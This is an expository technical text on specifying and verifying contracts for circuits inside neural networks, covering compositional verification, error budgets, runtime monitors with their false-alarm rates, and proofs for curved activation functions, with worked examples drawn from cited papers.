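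All these postconditions describe what the circuit writes. A contract should also list what the circuit leaves unchanged, which programmers call a frame condition. Without one, the circuit could write the correct signal to one channel and corrupt another circuit's signal on a different channel. In a weight-sparse model, an analyst can check most of this condition by reading the weights, because a neuron whose weight to a channel is zero adds nothing to that channel.

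The check has to cover all of a neuron's outgoing weights, including those missing from the circuit diagram. Even when the frame condition is true, the neuron can still have indirect effects through the normalisation scale.

### Matching the next precondition

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines controlled partly by neural networks, describes the usual division of labour. Engineers verify each component separately, then check whether the guarantees of one component satisfy the assumptions of another. For two components in sequence, N₁ followed by N₂, the rule is:

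- if every input in A makes N₁ produce an output in I,
- and every input in I makes N₂ produce an output in G,
- then every input in A makes the two together produce an output in G.

This is the same sequential composition rule that Hoare logic uses for two consecutive program statements. Gopinath and colleagues used it to split proofs about a collision-avoidance network at a middle layer.

The intermediate condition I is both N₁'s postcondition and N₂'s precondition. It must therefore contain the strongest postcondition of N₁ for A, which is the set of all outputs that N₁ produces from A, and lie inside the weakest precondition of N₂ for G. Any set that meets both requirements completes the proof. If the strongest postcondition isn't inside the weakest precondition, no choice of I will work, and the analyst has to narrow A or weaken G.

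Suppose the MLP neurons in the quotation circuit produce values of c from 2.5 to 3.5 at double marks, and the next component requires c to be at least 0.5 there. (These numbers are also invented.) The table shows four possible postconditions for the neurons.

| Postcondition at double marks | True of the neurons? | Enough for the next component? |
|---|---|---|
| c > 0 | Yes | No; it allows c = 0.1 |
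| c ≥ 0.5 | Yes | Yes, with nothing to spare |
| c ≥ 2.5 | Yes | Yes, with 2 to spare |
| 2.9 ≤ c ≤ 3.1 | No | Yes |

Both c ≥ 0.5 and c ≥ 2.5 complete the proof. The weaker condition is easier to prove, and a retrained model is more likely to satisfy it. The stronger one is better if anything else can alter c before it reaches the next component.

### How CoVeNN finds the condition in the middle

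Duong and colleagues built a tool, CoVeNN, that searches for intermediate conditions automatically. It uses an existing verifier, and its purpose is to prove properties of networks too large for that verifier to handle in one piece. All its intermediate conditions are boxes. The procedure has six steps:

1. **Cut.** CoVeNN divides the network into consecutive subnetworks. It prefers cuts that fall between layers, that few values cross and that come late in the network, and it makes the pieces as large as the verifier can handle.
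2. **Over-approximate.** The verifier calculates a range for every activation at each cut. These ranges are certain to contain the true values but may be much too wide. If they are already narrow enough to prove the final postcondition, CoVeNN stops here.
3. **Sample.** Otherwise, it uses gradients to search for inputs that make each activation at the cut as low or as high as possible. The extremes it finds give a second set of ranges, which are probably slightly too narrow.
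4. **Interpolate.** It guesses new bounds between the two sets. With a factor F between 0 and 1, the guess for an upper bound is U = U_sample + F·(U_over − U_sample), and the formula for lower bounds is the mirror image. To save time, it does this only for the activations with the widest ranges.
5. **Verify.** The verifier tries to prove each guess. For a lower bound L on an activation Y, it returns a number δ for which it has proved Y − L ≥ δ. If δ is zero or more, the guess is correct.
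6. **Loosen.** If δ is negative, the guess remains unproved, but the verifier has still shown that Y is at least L + δ. CoVeNN uses this looser bound instead and passes the new ranges on to the next subnetwork.

CoVeNN then tries the final postcondition again and, if necessary, repeats steps 3 to 6. In the experiments, it made at most four rounds. Its conclusion relies only on ranges that have been proved, so a bad guess can waste time but can't make the conclusion false. However, CoVeNN can run out of rounds and return "unknown" for a true property.

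The worked example is a small network with two inputs, x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The postcondition is that output y₁ exceeds output y₂. CoVeNN cuts the network where the later half receives only two activations from the earlier half, here called n₁ and n₂. The ranges below come from the conference slides by Duong and colleagues.

| Step | Range of n₁ | Range of n₂ | Does the earlier half guarantee it? | Does it ensure y₁ > y₂? |
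|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-approximate | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 | Yes | Not proved |
| Sample | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 | No | Yes |
| Interpolate | −3 to 3 | −5 to 5 | Not proved | Yes |
| Loosen | −4 to 4 | −7 to 7 | Yes | Yes |

The verifier proved that the final ranges ensure the postcondition, so the sampled and interpolated ranges, which lie inside them, ensure it too. However, the sampled and interpolated ranges fail as intermediate conditions because the earlier half may produce values outside them. The over-approximation contains every value the earlier half can produce, but it does not ensure the postcondition. Only the ranges in the last row meet both requirements.

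No single value of F in the formula gives the interpolated ranges, because the range for n₁ requires F = 1/3 and the range for n₂ requires F = 1/6. The submission version of *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* gives the factor as 0.5, which would produce ±3.5 and ±7. The slides give the interpolated ranges without the factor. The example still illustrates the method correctly, since the proof depends only on the final ranges.

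Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on seven networks with 20 properties each. CoVeNN proved 95 of the 140 properties, while the best existing verifier proved 14 on its own. Without the sampling and loosening steps, CoVeNN proved only 45. For the largest network, which has 110 layers and about a million neurons, CoVeNN split the network into three pieces and proved 13 of the 20 properties.

Most of the gain comes from using less memory. The existing verifiers ran out of memory on the larger networks, even with 24 gigabytes on the graphics card. Duong and colleagues also compared the tools on residual networks of increasing depth, with ten properties each. On the three smallest, which the existing verifiers could handle unaided, CoVeNN proved no more properties than the better of them. Splitting a proof therefore makes it feasible to verify larger networks, but it doesn't give tighter bounds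 than a verifier that can process the whole network at once.

### A budget for everything outside the circuit

CoVeNN can apply the composition rule directly because each cut crosses every connection between the earlier and later layers, including any residual connection that bypasses a block. Nothing can therefore change the values between one subnetwork's output and the next one's input.

The rest of the network also writes to a circuit's residual channels. If v is what the circuit writes and u is the sum of all other writes, the next component reads c = v + u. A true postcondition about v doesn't guarantee anything about c unless the contract also limits u.

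The contract therefore needs a budget B for outside contributions, and the composition rule needs an extra condition:

- for every input in A, the circuit writes a v that satisfies its postcondition;
- whenever this happens, the other writes satisfy |u| ≤ B;
- every such v and u add up to a c that satisfies the next precondition.

If the circuit guarantees v ≥ 2.5 and the next component needs c ≥ 0.5, the budget can be as large as 2. A circuit that guarantees only v ≥ 1 leaves a budget of 0.5. The budget is an assumption about the rest of the network, so someone has to prove or at least measure it. If the next component reads the channel after normalisation, the contract also needs a range for the scale.

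Outside contributions can exceed the budget together even when each one is tiny. As an invented example, suppose that 32 unrelated components each add either 0.02 or −0.02 to the channel. In the worst case, the contributions all have the same sign, and their total size is 32 × 0.02 = 0.64. That exceeds a budget of 0.5, so the contract for the circuit with v ≥ 1 fails.

If the signs are instead independent and equally likely, the sum has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √32, or about 0.11. The sum falls below −0.5 only if at least 29 of the 32 signs are negative, which happens about once in 780,000 cases. With 128 such components, the worst case would be four times as large but the standard deviation only twice as large.

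If the budget were set at a few standard deviations, the contract would hold only with high probability, and a model that processes billions of tokens would regularly encounter one-in-780,000 cases. Independence is also a strong assumption for components that all process the same text. If every pair of contributions had a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation would double to about 0.23, and a sum of −0.5 would be only a little over two standard deviations from the mean.

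An analyst can often shrink the worst case without assuming anything about probability. In a weight-sparse model, many neurons have no weight to the channel, so the analyst can leave them out of the sum. If a few components make most of the outside contributions, the analyst can give them their own contracts, which may bound their writes more tightly on the prompts that matter. The analyst can also start the next contract at c itself, after all the additions, but connecting that contract to the circuit that writes v still requires accounting for u.

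### Compact proofs and errors that compound

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove a transformer's accuracy from an explanation of how it works, and had to bound many small leftover terms of this kind. They trained 151 very small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer with a single attention head, and no MLP or normalisation. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the number one below it, so most of its attention goes to the largest, which it copies to the output.

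The theorems give a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences. This is weaker than a contract, because it doesn't identify the sequences on which the model is right. Gross and colleagues devised 102 ways to prove the bound. They describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation", because it must allow for the most damaging values of the unexplained parts.

The slowest strategy runs the model on every sequence. A much shorter one checks only sequences with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues prove that if a model is right on all the simple sequences that one can form from a longer mixture in this way, it is also right on the mixture. Shorter proofs still avoid checking all combinations of three numbers by bounding parts of the calculation separately. These are the averages across the 151 models:

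| Strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Bound parts separately, keeping shared variation together | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Bound parts separately, without that step | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

Checking only the simple sequences takes about four million times less computation than running every sequence, and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The shortest proofs lower it much more, and a few guarantee almost nothing. Among proofs of the same length, bounds were tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely.

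The difference between the last two rows comes from what Gross and colleagues call the "mean+diff trick". Suppose that a proof needs the smallest possible value of f(x, y) + g(y, z). Minimising f and g separately is quick, but it lets y take one value in f and a different value in g, which can never happen. The trick splits g into its average over z, which depends only on y, and a remainder. The average stays with f, and only the remainder gets a separate bound:

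min (f + g) ≥ min (f + average of g) + min (g − average of g).

The same idea can keep a circuit within its budget. In another invented example, the circuit's write v lies between 1 and 4, and an outside component always writes −0.3v plus a remainder of at most 0.05 in size. If an analyst keeps the predictable part, −0.3v, together with v, then the sum c equals 0.7v plus the remainder. That is at least 0.65, which meets the next component's requirement of 0.5. Bounding the two writes separately gives a minimum of −0.25, because it adds the smallest v, 1, to the lowest outside write, −1.25, even though no single input produces both. In Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit, the predictable part would be large because one attention layer mostly amplifies what an earlier layer wrote.

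This only works when the analyst knows of some pattern in the contributions. Gross and colleagues call what remains after removing every known pattern "structureless error", and they identify its compounding as a key obstacle. In their models, the attention scores come from a product of several matrices. The product's largest component is about 620 times the size of the next, so replacing the whole product with that component causes only a small error. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftovers combine in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guaranteed accuracy became trivial.

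A long chain of contracts can fail in the same way. Suppose each component is accurate to within 0.1 and can double any error in its input. After ten components, the worst-case error is 0.1 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 102, even if errors in the real network mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in practice. They suggest future work might replace worst-case bounds with estimates for typical cases.

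### Small errors in each component

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, approach the same problem with probabilities. They treat an explanation of a network as a second, readable program that is supposed to compute the same thing step by step. Since the network works with vectors and the readable program with symbols, each step needs a translation in both directions. They then set out four main conditions, which they call axioms, for the explanation to be valid:

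- **Component equivalence.** Translate the activations entering a component into symbols and apply the matching step of the readable program. The result should equal the translation of the activations that leave the component.
- **Prefix equivalence.** Run the readable program from the original input up to the same point, so that any earlier mistakes carry over. The result should again match the network's translated activations.
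- **Component replaceability.** Replace one component of the network with the matching step and run the rest of the network as usual. The final output should stay the same.
- **Prefix replaceability.** Replace everything up to that component. The final output should still stay the same.

Each condition must hold with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs from a chosen distribution, so an analyst can test it on a sample. Component equivalence is similar to a postcondition that a component's output is close to that of a stated function, except that it allows some failures. Prefix equivalence tests whether the steps still work when chained together.

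The component conditions don't ensure the prefix conditions with the same ε. If each step fails on at most a share ε of inputs, and the failures fall on different inputs, up to a share iε of inputs may have failed after i steps. With an error of 1 percent per step, that could be every input after 100 steps. If the failures are independent, every step succeeds on at least a share (1 − ε)ⁱ of inputs, which is about 37 percent after 100 steps.

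Palumbo and colleagues could derive such a bound for replaceability only under very strong assumptions. The translations must be exact inverses of each other, and every component of the network must be invertible, which a ReLU is not.

Their main case study is a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x₀ or not x₂", and up to five variables. They found that the first layer parses the formula into clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons test the formula under different assignments of true and false to its variables, and the model outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough.

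To show why the prefix conditions matter, the researchers damaged the explanation of the parsing step by replacing each clause with a random one 1 percent of the time. With ten clauses per formula, this affected a little over 9 percent of the formulas. The component error rates of the two later steps didn't change, because the component tests start from the network's own activations. But the prefix error rate rose from 18.2 to 21.2 percent for the 34 neurons and from 1.3 to 3.2 percent for the final answer.

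Adding up the component errors of the three steps gives a very pessimistic worst case, in which the damaged explanation and the network give different final answers on 28 percent of formulas. The measured rate is about a ninth of that, which could only be found by testing the steps together. Many errors about single neurons disappear in the last step, because one active neuron is enough for the answer "satisfiable" and several neurons usually respond to the same formula.

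The measured error also depends on how strictly one compares the activations. Palumbo and colleagues examined a second model, which adds two numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 113, using sines and cosines as intermediate results. When they rounded the output of one component to one decimal place, they could not establish any agreement between the network and the explanation. When they instead counted two values as equal if the rest of the calculation treats them identically, the two matched on every test input. The more lenient comparison is often the right one for a contract, because it requires only the precision that the next component needs. But Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that it is a weaker test of whether the explanation describes what happens inside the network.

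Palumbo and colleagues also sketch how to apply the conditions to a circuit. Heads outside the circuit are treated as steps that do nothing relevant to the task, so the explanation in effect sets their budget to zero. Replacing the circuit's steps one at a time can then miss a mistake. If two heads carry copies of the same information and the explanation is wrong about both, replacing either one may leave the output unchanged, because the other still supplies the correct signal. They propose a stronger condition that covers every subset of replacements, but say that nobody can check it efficiently in its current form.

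## Deciding what the circuit owes on all other inputs

The quotation circuit is needed only while a string is open, but its attention head writes to the residual stream at every token of every prompt. Other circuits read the same stream, and their contracts set a limit on outside writes. If the quotation circuit's contract covers only open strings, we can't tell how much of that limit the circuit uses up on the rest of the text.

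For inputs that violate the precondition, an analyst can write a contract that guarantees nothing, bounds the output, requires an output near zero when the circuit's trigger is absent, or relies on a monitor that detects the violation and switches to a fallback.

By default, the contract guarantees nothing for inputs that violate the precondition. This keeps the contract short and makes a retrained circuit more likely to satisfy it. It is also sufficient if an earlier component's postcondition ensures the precondition on every permitted prompt, because the other inputs then never reach the circuit. Such a postcondition is hard to prove in a language model, so the analyst usually needs at least a bound on the circuit's output when the precondition fails.

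### Bounds that hold for every input

Some bounds follow from the operations a circuit uses. The two-input circuit computes y = 2·ReLU(a − b) − 1. The ReLU is never negative, so y is at least −1 for all real a and b. If a and b both lie between −10 and 10, then a − b is at most 20 and y is at most 39.

Whether a range from −1 to 39 is tight enough depends on what the next component requires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it reads the sum of y and another circuit's write, which is always at least 2.5, and that it requires a sum of at least 0.5. The sum can't fall below 1.5, so the two-input circuit can't violate this requirement, whatever a and b are. If the next component also requires the sum to stay below 20, the upper bound of 39 is too loose to guarantee that, even if y rarely exceeds 7 in practice.

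Attention heads have a bound of this kind too. A softmax head outputs a weighted average of its value vectors, so the output can't leave the range of those values. If the classifier's values in the quotation circuit lie between −4 and 4 at every token, so does their average. This holds for any query, detector scores and prompt length, so the bound needs no conditions on them. But the range also includes the wrong sign at full strength, so the bound limits how much the head can disturb other circuits without ensuring the right quotation mark.

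Normalisation limits the values. Layer normalisation subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so a vector with d channels has a length of at most √d before a learned gain and bias rescale and shift it. Gao and colleagues use RMSNorm, a variant that skips the subtraction but has the same limit, about 45.3 for their 2,048 channels. They fold the gain into the weights that follow.

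A value computed with weights w is then at most 45.3 times the length of w, apart from a constant bias. The bound is about 22.6 for a single weight of 0.5. For four weights of 0.5 it is 45.3, half the sum of four separate bounds, because the four channels share one cap. Sparse weights usually lower the bound because having fewer nonzero weights tends to make w shorter.

Even so, a value reaches 22.6 only if the whole residual stream at that token is concentrated in one channel. If typical values are near 3, this bound is too loose for most budgets. One-sided bounds can be much tighter. The MLP neurons in these models use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that never falls below about −0.17, so a neuron with a weight of 1 to some channel can raise that channel a lot but lower it by at most about 0.17.

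### Near-zero output when the trigger is absent

Most text doesn't contain a given circuit's trigger, so requiring the circuit to write almost nothing on such text leaves more of other circuits' budgets unused than a general bound does. The quotation head seems to meet this requirement, since its write is near zero outside strings. But a plain softmax head has to place all its attention somewhere, so its write can be near zero only if the values it attends to are near zero or cancel out. A contract for this head therefore needs a condition on the values. If the classifier is at most 0.1 in magnitude at every token, its attention-weighted average is too.

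Some of Gao and colleagues' other models have attention sinks, which give a head another way to stay silent. A sink is a learned constant z₀ in the denominator of the attention weights:

aᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₀) + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)),

where zᵢ is the score of token i. Attention that goes to the sink adds nothing to the output. In the model with the bracket circuit, one head uses a strong sink as a threshold. On flat lists and outside lists its scores are far below the sink, and it writes a "nested list" signal only when they are far above.

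Suppose, using invented numbers, that the sink's score is 8, every token's score is at most 0, and the values are at most 4 in size. In a 20-token prompt, the tokens together get at most 0.7 percent of the attention, so the head writes at most 0.03. In a 256-token prompt, they can get up to 7.9 percent, so the head writes at most 0.32. A guarantee that the head's output stays near zero may therefore need a limit on the prompt's length.

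The resting output can be nonzero. The two-input circuit outputs exactly −1 whenever a ≤ b, and other components can treat this output as a constant.

A contract needs a separate case for intermediate inputs, because it can't require every input to produce either a resting output or a full one. In the toy circuit s = 2c, c = 0.05 gives a near-resting output of 0.1 and c = 0.5 gives the full margin of 1, but values of c between 0.05 and 0.5 give outputs between 0.1 and 1. The same applies to any circuit whose output changes continuously with its inputs.

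### Several cases in one contract

An analyst can combine these choices by listing several conditions, each with its own guarantee. Whenever an input meets a condition, the matching guarantee must hold, and an input that meets two conditions gets both guarantees. Formally, this is a single contract whose precondition admits every input and whose postcondition reads "if A₁ then G₁, and if A₂ then G₂", and so on. For the two-input circuit, it could look like this:

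| Inputs | Guarantee | Response while the network runs |
|---|---|---|
| a from 2 to 4, b from 0 to 3, and a − b ≥ 1 | y from 1 to 7 | Use the output |
| a ≤ b, both from −10 to 10 | y = −1 | Treat the circuit as off |
| All other a and b from −10 to 10 | y from −1 to 39 | Warn and use a fallback |
| Everything else | y ≥ −1 | Warn and use a fallback |

The point (2, 1.5) belongs in the third row because y is 0 at that point, which is neither on nor off. The point (10, 2) also belongs in that row because a is outside its observed range.

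Each row has its own proof, so if one proof fails, the others still hold. Coverage should also be reported separately for each row, because a contract that covers every prompt is of little use if nine in ten fall into the third row.

### Detecting a violation and handing over

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends the Simplex architecture for machines such as drones. In this architecture, a capable neural controller runs until a monitor detects a problem, and then a switch gives control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. The paper also recommends that a component output "unknown" or a degraded status when its assumptions fail. A circuit has no such output, so the monitor has to supply one.

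With a monitor that checks the precondition exactly, the contract guarantees that, on every input, either the monitor warns or the output satisfies the postcondition. This guarantee is useful only if warnings are rare, because a monitor that always warns would make it true of any circuit.

The choice of fallback depends on the task. For closing quotations, a short ordinary program can look back through the text for the opening mark. Few of a language model's skills can be replaced this way. One could instead fix what the circuit writes at its average value, which removes a bad signal but doesn't supply the right answer, or withhold the model's output.

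For a small circuit, checking the postcondition may be just as easy. Running the toy circuit and testing whether s is at least 1 in size takes no more work than testing c. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) uses a related idea for neural certificates, which are learned functions that prove a controller safe if they meet certain conditions. A monitor checks those conditions only for the states the system could reach in the near future, instead of proving them everywhere in advance. If it finds a violation, it warns and can trigger a fail-safe response. A precondition check is still necessary when the postcondition mentions something unavailable at run time, such as the true label, or when the fallback has to start early.

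### A proof that depends on a monitor

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) combines a proof about a driving network developed by Audi with a monitor that checks the proof's assumption. The network, a standby for the main system, takes camera images and outputs the car's next waypoint and orientation. One would like to prove, for example, that its output never corresponds to steering left when the road bends right. But nobody can write "the road bends right" as a formula over pixels, and the network is too large for a solver to analyse in full.

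To express the condition, they trained a small classifier to predict from a layer near the network's output whether the road bends right. They left out all earlier layers to make the problem smaller. The solver then searches for an activation vector that the classifier classifies as a right bend and that makes the remaining layers output a forbidden direction. If no such vector exists, no image classified as a right bend can make the network output a forbidden direction.

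A search over all the activations that arbitrary pixel values could produce finds counterexamples that experts reject as irrelevant, such as images without any texture. Cheng and colleagues therefore restricted the search to a region around the activations recorded on the training images. If a neuron's recorded values run from −0.1 to 0.6, for instance, the proof assumes that its value always stays in that range. The training images can't guarantee this, so a monitor checks the activations while the car drives and warns when one falls outside its range, because the proof doesn't apply there.

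The data came from a section of the German A9 motorway, in different lanes and weather. Under the monitored assumption, they proved that the network's steering output is never far to the left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it is never straight ahead there, and suspect that the network itself is the reason. They also could not express some conditions, such as whether there are vehicles in adjacent lanes. A classifier for this did little better than chance, probably because layers near the output have already discarded information that doesn't affect steering.

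A minimum and maximum for each neuron were often not enough, because the box they defined admitted too many combinations of values that the training images never produced. In some cases, Cheng and colleagues also recorded the smallest and largest difference between each neuron and the next one in its layer. The monitor can check these too, because n neurons add only n − 1 differences and a graphics processor can compute them in parallel. Neighbouring neurons in a layer have no special relationship, but in a disentangled circuit an analyst can read from the weights which differences matter.

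The proof also assumes that the classifier is always right. Cheng and colleagues write γ for the probability that the road bends right but the classifier misses it. The proof skips those images, so Cheng and colleagues claim the result only with probability 1 − γ, provided the network's output was safe on all the training images. If the classifier instead accepts an image of a straight road, the proof still holds, but it may be harder to find.

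The figure 1 − γ can make the guarantee seem stronger than it is, because γ is a share of all images. Suppose the road bends right in 10 percent of images and the classifier misses a fifth of those. Then γ is 2 percent and the claim holds with probability 98 percent, but the proof doesn't cover 20 percent of the right-hand bends. The same problem arises in the quotation circuit if its contract refers to "strings opened with a double mark" and uses the sign of channel 460 to identify them. The sign then serves as the classifier, so the contract should state the sign's error rate on those strings.

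### False alarms and missed cases

A check against fixed ranges catches every violation of those ranges, but it can miss an input that is unfamiliar, or that the network gets wrong, if the activations stay in range. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, separate three things that monitors check for: conditions outside those the system was designed for, inputs unlike the training data, and signs that the model is failing. They stress that unfamiliarity is at best a rough proxy for error, because networks get some unfamiliar inputs right and some familiar ones wrong. To compare monitors, they measure the dangerous cases a monitor stops, the dangerous cases it lets through and the safe cases it rejects.

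Reducing false alarms usually means missing more errors. Before the Audi study, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka described a monitor in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018). It stored the on/off patterns of one layer for all correctly classified training images, and issued a warning when a new pattern differed from every stored one by more than a set number of neurons. The table shows the results for a network that reads handwritten digits and misreads 1.19 percent of them. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

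| Neurons that may differ | Images with a warning | Warnings that were real errors | Errors with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 16% |

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) reports that range monitors on a laboratory race track gave too many false alarms, partly because of small changes in lighting. Cheng calculated how far small disturbances could move each training image's activations and widened the ranges accordingly, so that any input close enough to a training image passes without a warning. False alarms fell from 0.62 to 0.125 percent, while the monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. Some other monitors gave no false alarms but hardly ever gave any warnings.

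Widening a contract's ranges has another drawback, because the proof must then cover the wider region. The proof must also cover the extra cases if a few neurons are allowed to fall outside their ranges. Otherwise, a monitor that allows two such neurons accepts vectors outside the proved box, where the postcondition may fail.

Monitors for language models also need lower false-alarm rates than these, because they may check a circuit at every token. If false alarms at different tokens were independent, a rate of 1 percent per token would cause at least one false alarm in 92 percent of 256-token prompts, and even a rate of 0.125 percent would cause one in 27 percent.

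Range monitors with low false-alarm rates can still miss most abnormal inputs. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) describes a hardware monitor for a small network that sorts photographs into ten classes. The monitor tracks eight summary numbers, such as the largest activation in one layer and the network's confidence, and has a separate range for each number and predicted class. Its false-alarm rate on ordinary test images was 1.03 percent, but it flagged only 13.6 percent of images of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. It flagged 76.2 percent of images with severely altered contrast and 15.3 percent of those with heavy fog. For many other kinds of image damage, it flagged less than 2.3 percent.

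More elaborate statistics didn't help. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance of the eight values caught only 4.9 percent of the house numbers, and one using 232 values caught 5.4 percent. Sateesan and Dushku explain that some ordinary photographs are hard to classify and produce much the same uncertainty in the network as house numbers do, so no threshold separates the two groups well.

The monitor did better with damaged weights, which matter for contracts because a proof applies only to the weights that were analysed. Of 18 copies of the network with random bit flips, eight kept their accuracy and triggered about as many warnings as the intact network. The other ten lost at least 49.6 percentage points of accuracy, and the monitor flagged between 66.5 and 100 percent of their images. Since such damage persists, one can wait for two warnings in three consecutive images before raising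 an alarm. This doesn't help with a single strange input, but if warnings are independent, it lowers the false-alarm rate from about 1 percent per image to about 0.03 percent per group of three.

Many small boxes exclude more of the empty space between groups of activations than one large box does. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) groups each class's training images by their activations and draws a box around each group, using up to about 70 boxes per class for one dataset. It then scores a new image by how many limits the image breaks, or by how far it breaks them. The method is competitive with the best alternatives, but a threshold that caught 95 percent of images from clearly different datasets also flagged 18 to 43 percent of familiar images. When the other datasets resembled the training data,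 it flagged 34 to 74 percent of familiar images. A contract based on such boxes would also need a proof for each box.

The network's own confidence cannot replace a monitor, because it can be high even on inputs unlike the training data. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (2023), Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan showed 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. The network chose a digit with a probability above 95 percent for about 4,000 of them. They conclude that the field still lacks a rigorous way to design and validate monitors that detect such inputs.

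### What data can show about violations

Before a monitor goes into use, an analyst can estimate how often it will warn by testing the precondition on new prompts. Suppose 3,000 independent prompts produce no violation. If the true violation rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.001. The 95 percent upper bound on the violation rate is therefore about 0.1 percent. When n prompts produce no violation, the bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of one in a million requires about three million prompts without a violation.

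The prompts need to be different from those used to set the ranges, which satisfy the precondition by construction. Some new prompts will fall outside the recorded ranges even if they are the same kind of text. A new value exceeds the largest of n earlier ones with probability 1/(n + 1), and falls below the smallest with the same probability. With ten activations and 3,000 recorded prompts, up to 20/3,001 of new prompts, or about 0.7 percent, will violate at least one limit on average.

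The samples also have to be independent. If 3,000 tokens come from only 12 files, and tokens from the same file tend to satisfy or violate the precondition together, the sample may carry little more information than 12 independent observations. With 12 observations, the upper bound is about 22 percent.

The bound applies only to prompts from the same distribution. It no longer holds if users move to a different kind of code, or if someone searches for prompts that break the circuit. A monitor is still useful then, because a rise in the warning rate suggests that the distribution has changed. An absence of warnings is weaker evidence that it hasn't, because the new prompts may produce activations within the old ranges.

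### Activations that are in range but mean something else

A monitor that reads only the circuit's inputs cannot distinguish two prompts that produce the same input values, even if those values mean "nested list" on one prompt and come from something else on the other. This is true whether the monitor uses ranges, distances or a learned classifier.

Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit has this weakness. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, and the size of the average represents nesting depth. Unmatched open brackets in a code comment raise the average, so a flat list after the comment can look nested. Gao and colleagues used this to make the model close a flat list with two brackets. In a very long nested list, the extra tokens lower the average, and the model closes the list with only one bracket. In both cases, the average may be well within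 its normal range. The later part of the circuit responds correctly to the value it receives, so it can satisfy its contract even though the model's answer is wrong.

A monitor can catch such cases only with information from outside the circuit's inputs. For example, it could count the brackets in the text while ignoring comments. But a program that does this reliably could also choose the closing bracket itself. For skills that no ordinary program can check, the contract has to include a separate assumption about what the activations mean, and the absence of alarms from the monitor is no evidence that this assumption holds.

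## Proving the contract and testing whether it says anything

To prove a contract, a verifier searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies the precondition but leads to an output that violates the postcondition. If the verifier can show that no such input exists, the contract is true. For the two-input circuit, y = 2·ReLU(a − b) − 1, the query is to find a and b such that

2 ≤ a ≤ 4, 0 ≤ b ≤ 3, a − b ≥ 1 and y < 1.

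There are none, because y is at least 1 whenever a − b is.

A postcondition with several parts needs one query per part. To prove that y lies between 1 and 7, the verifier searches once for y < 1 and once for y > 7. This also works for postconditions that involve the input, such as the sign and margin required of the toy quotation circuit. One query combines c ≥ 0.5 with s < 1, and another combines c ≤ −0.5 with s > −1.

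If the verifier returns a counterexample, the analyst can run the circuit on it and see the failure. If the verifier runs out of time, the analyst still doesn't know whether the contract holds.

Small circuits make these queries much easier. A circuit with ten ReLU neurons has at most 1,024 (2¹⁰) on/off patterns, and the verifier can check each as a set of linear conditions. It can also skip the layers before the circuit. But a circuit with few nodes can still have many inputs. The quotation head reads two numbers per token, or 512 numbers in a 256-token prompt.

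### When the functions are curved

Checking cases this way is exact only for piecewise linear functions. The MLP neurons in Gao and colleagues' models use GELU, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If GELU replaces ReLU in the two-input circuit, the contract above becomes false, because at a = 2 and b = 1, GELU(1) is about 0.84 and y is only 0.68. The precondition has to change to about a − b ≥ 1.15.

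Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* that a single split at zero removes the approximation error for a ReLU, but GELU is still curved after any split. The verifier must therefore keep splitting the input range until the two lines that enclose the curve are close enough together. Over a range of width w, the line joining the curve's two ends is off by at most about 0.1w². Halving the range cuts that bound to a quarter, but never to zero. With enough splits, the verifier should be able to prove a contract that holds with some slack, but it may never settle one that only just holds.

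Shi and colleagues choose the splitting points in advance so that the lines on both sides fit as tightly as possible. They tested their verifier on image classifiers, using only images that a simpler method couldn't verify and for which an attack found no counterexample. For a GELU network with four layers of 100 neurons, splitting raised the number of verified images from 44 to 82 out of 100. With 500 neurons per layer, the number rose only from 27 to 39. The verifier also handled small vision transformers, including one with two layers and six heads, where splitting raised the number from 7 to 56 out of 69.

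Softmax is curved too, but its exact worst case is sometimes easy to calculate. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) considers a head whose values are fixed and whose scores each lie in a known range. It proves that the output is lowest when each score is at either the minimum or the maximum of its range. Twenty tokens have about a million such combinations, but only 21 need checking once the tokens are sorted by value.

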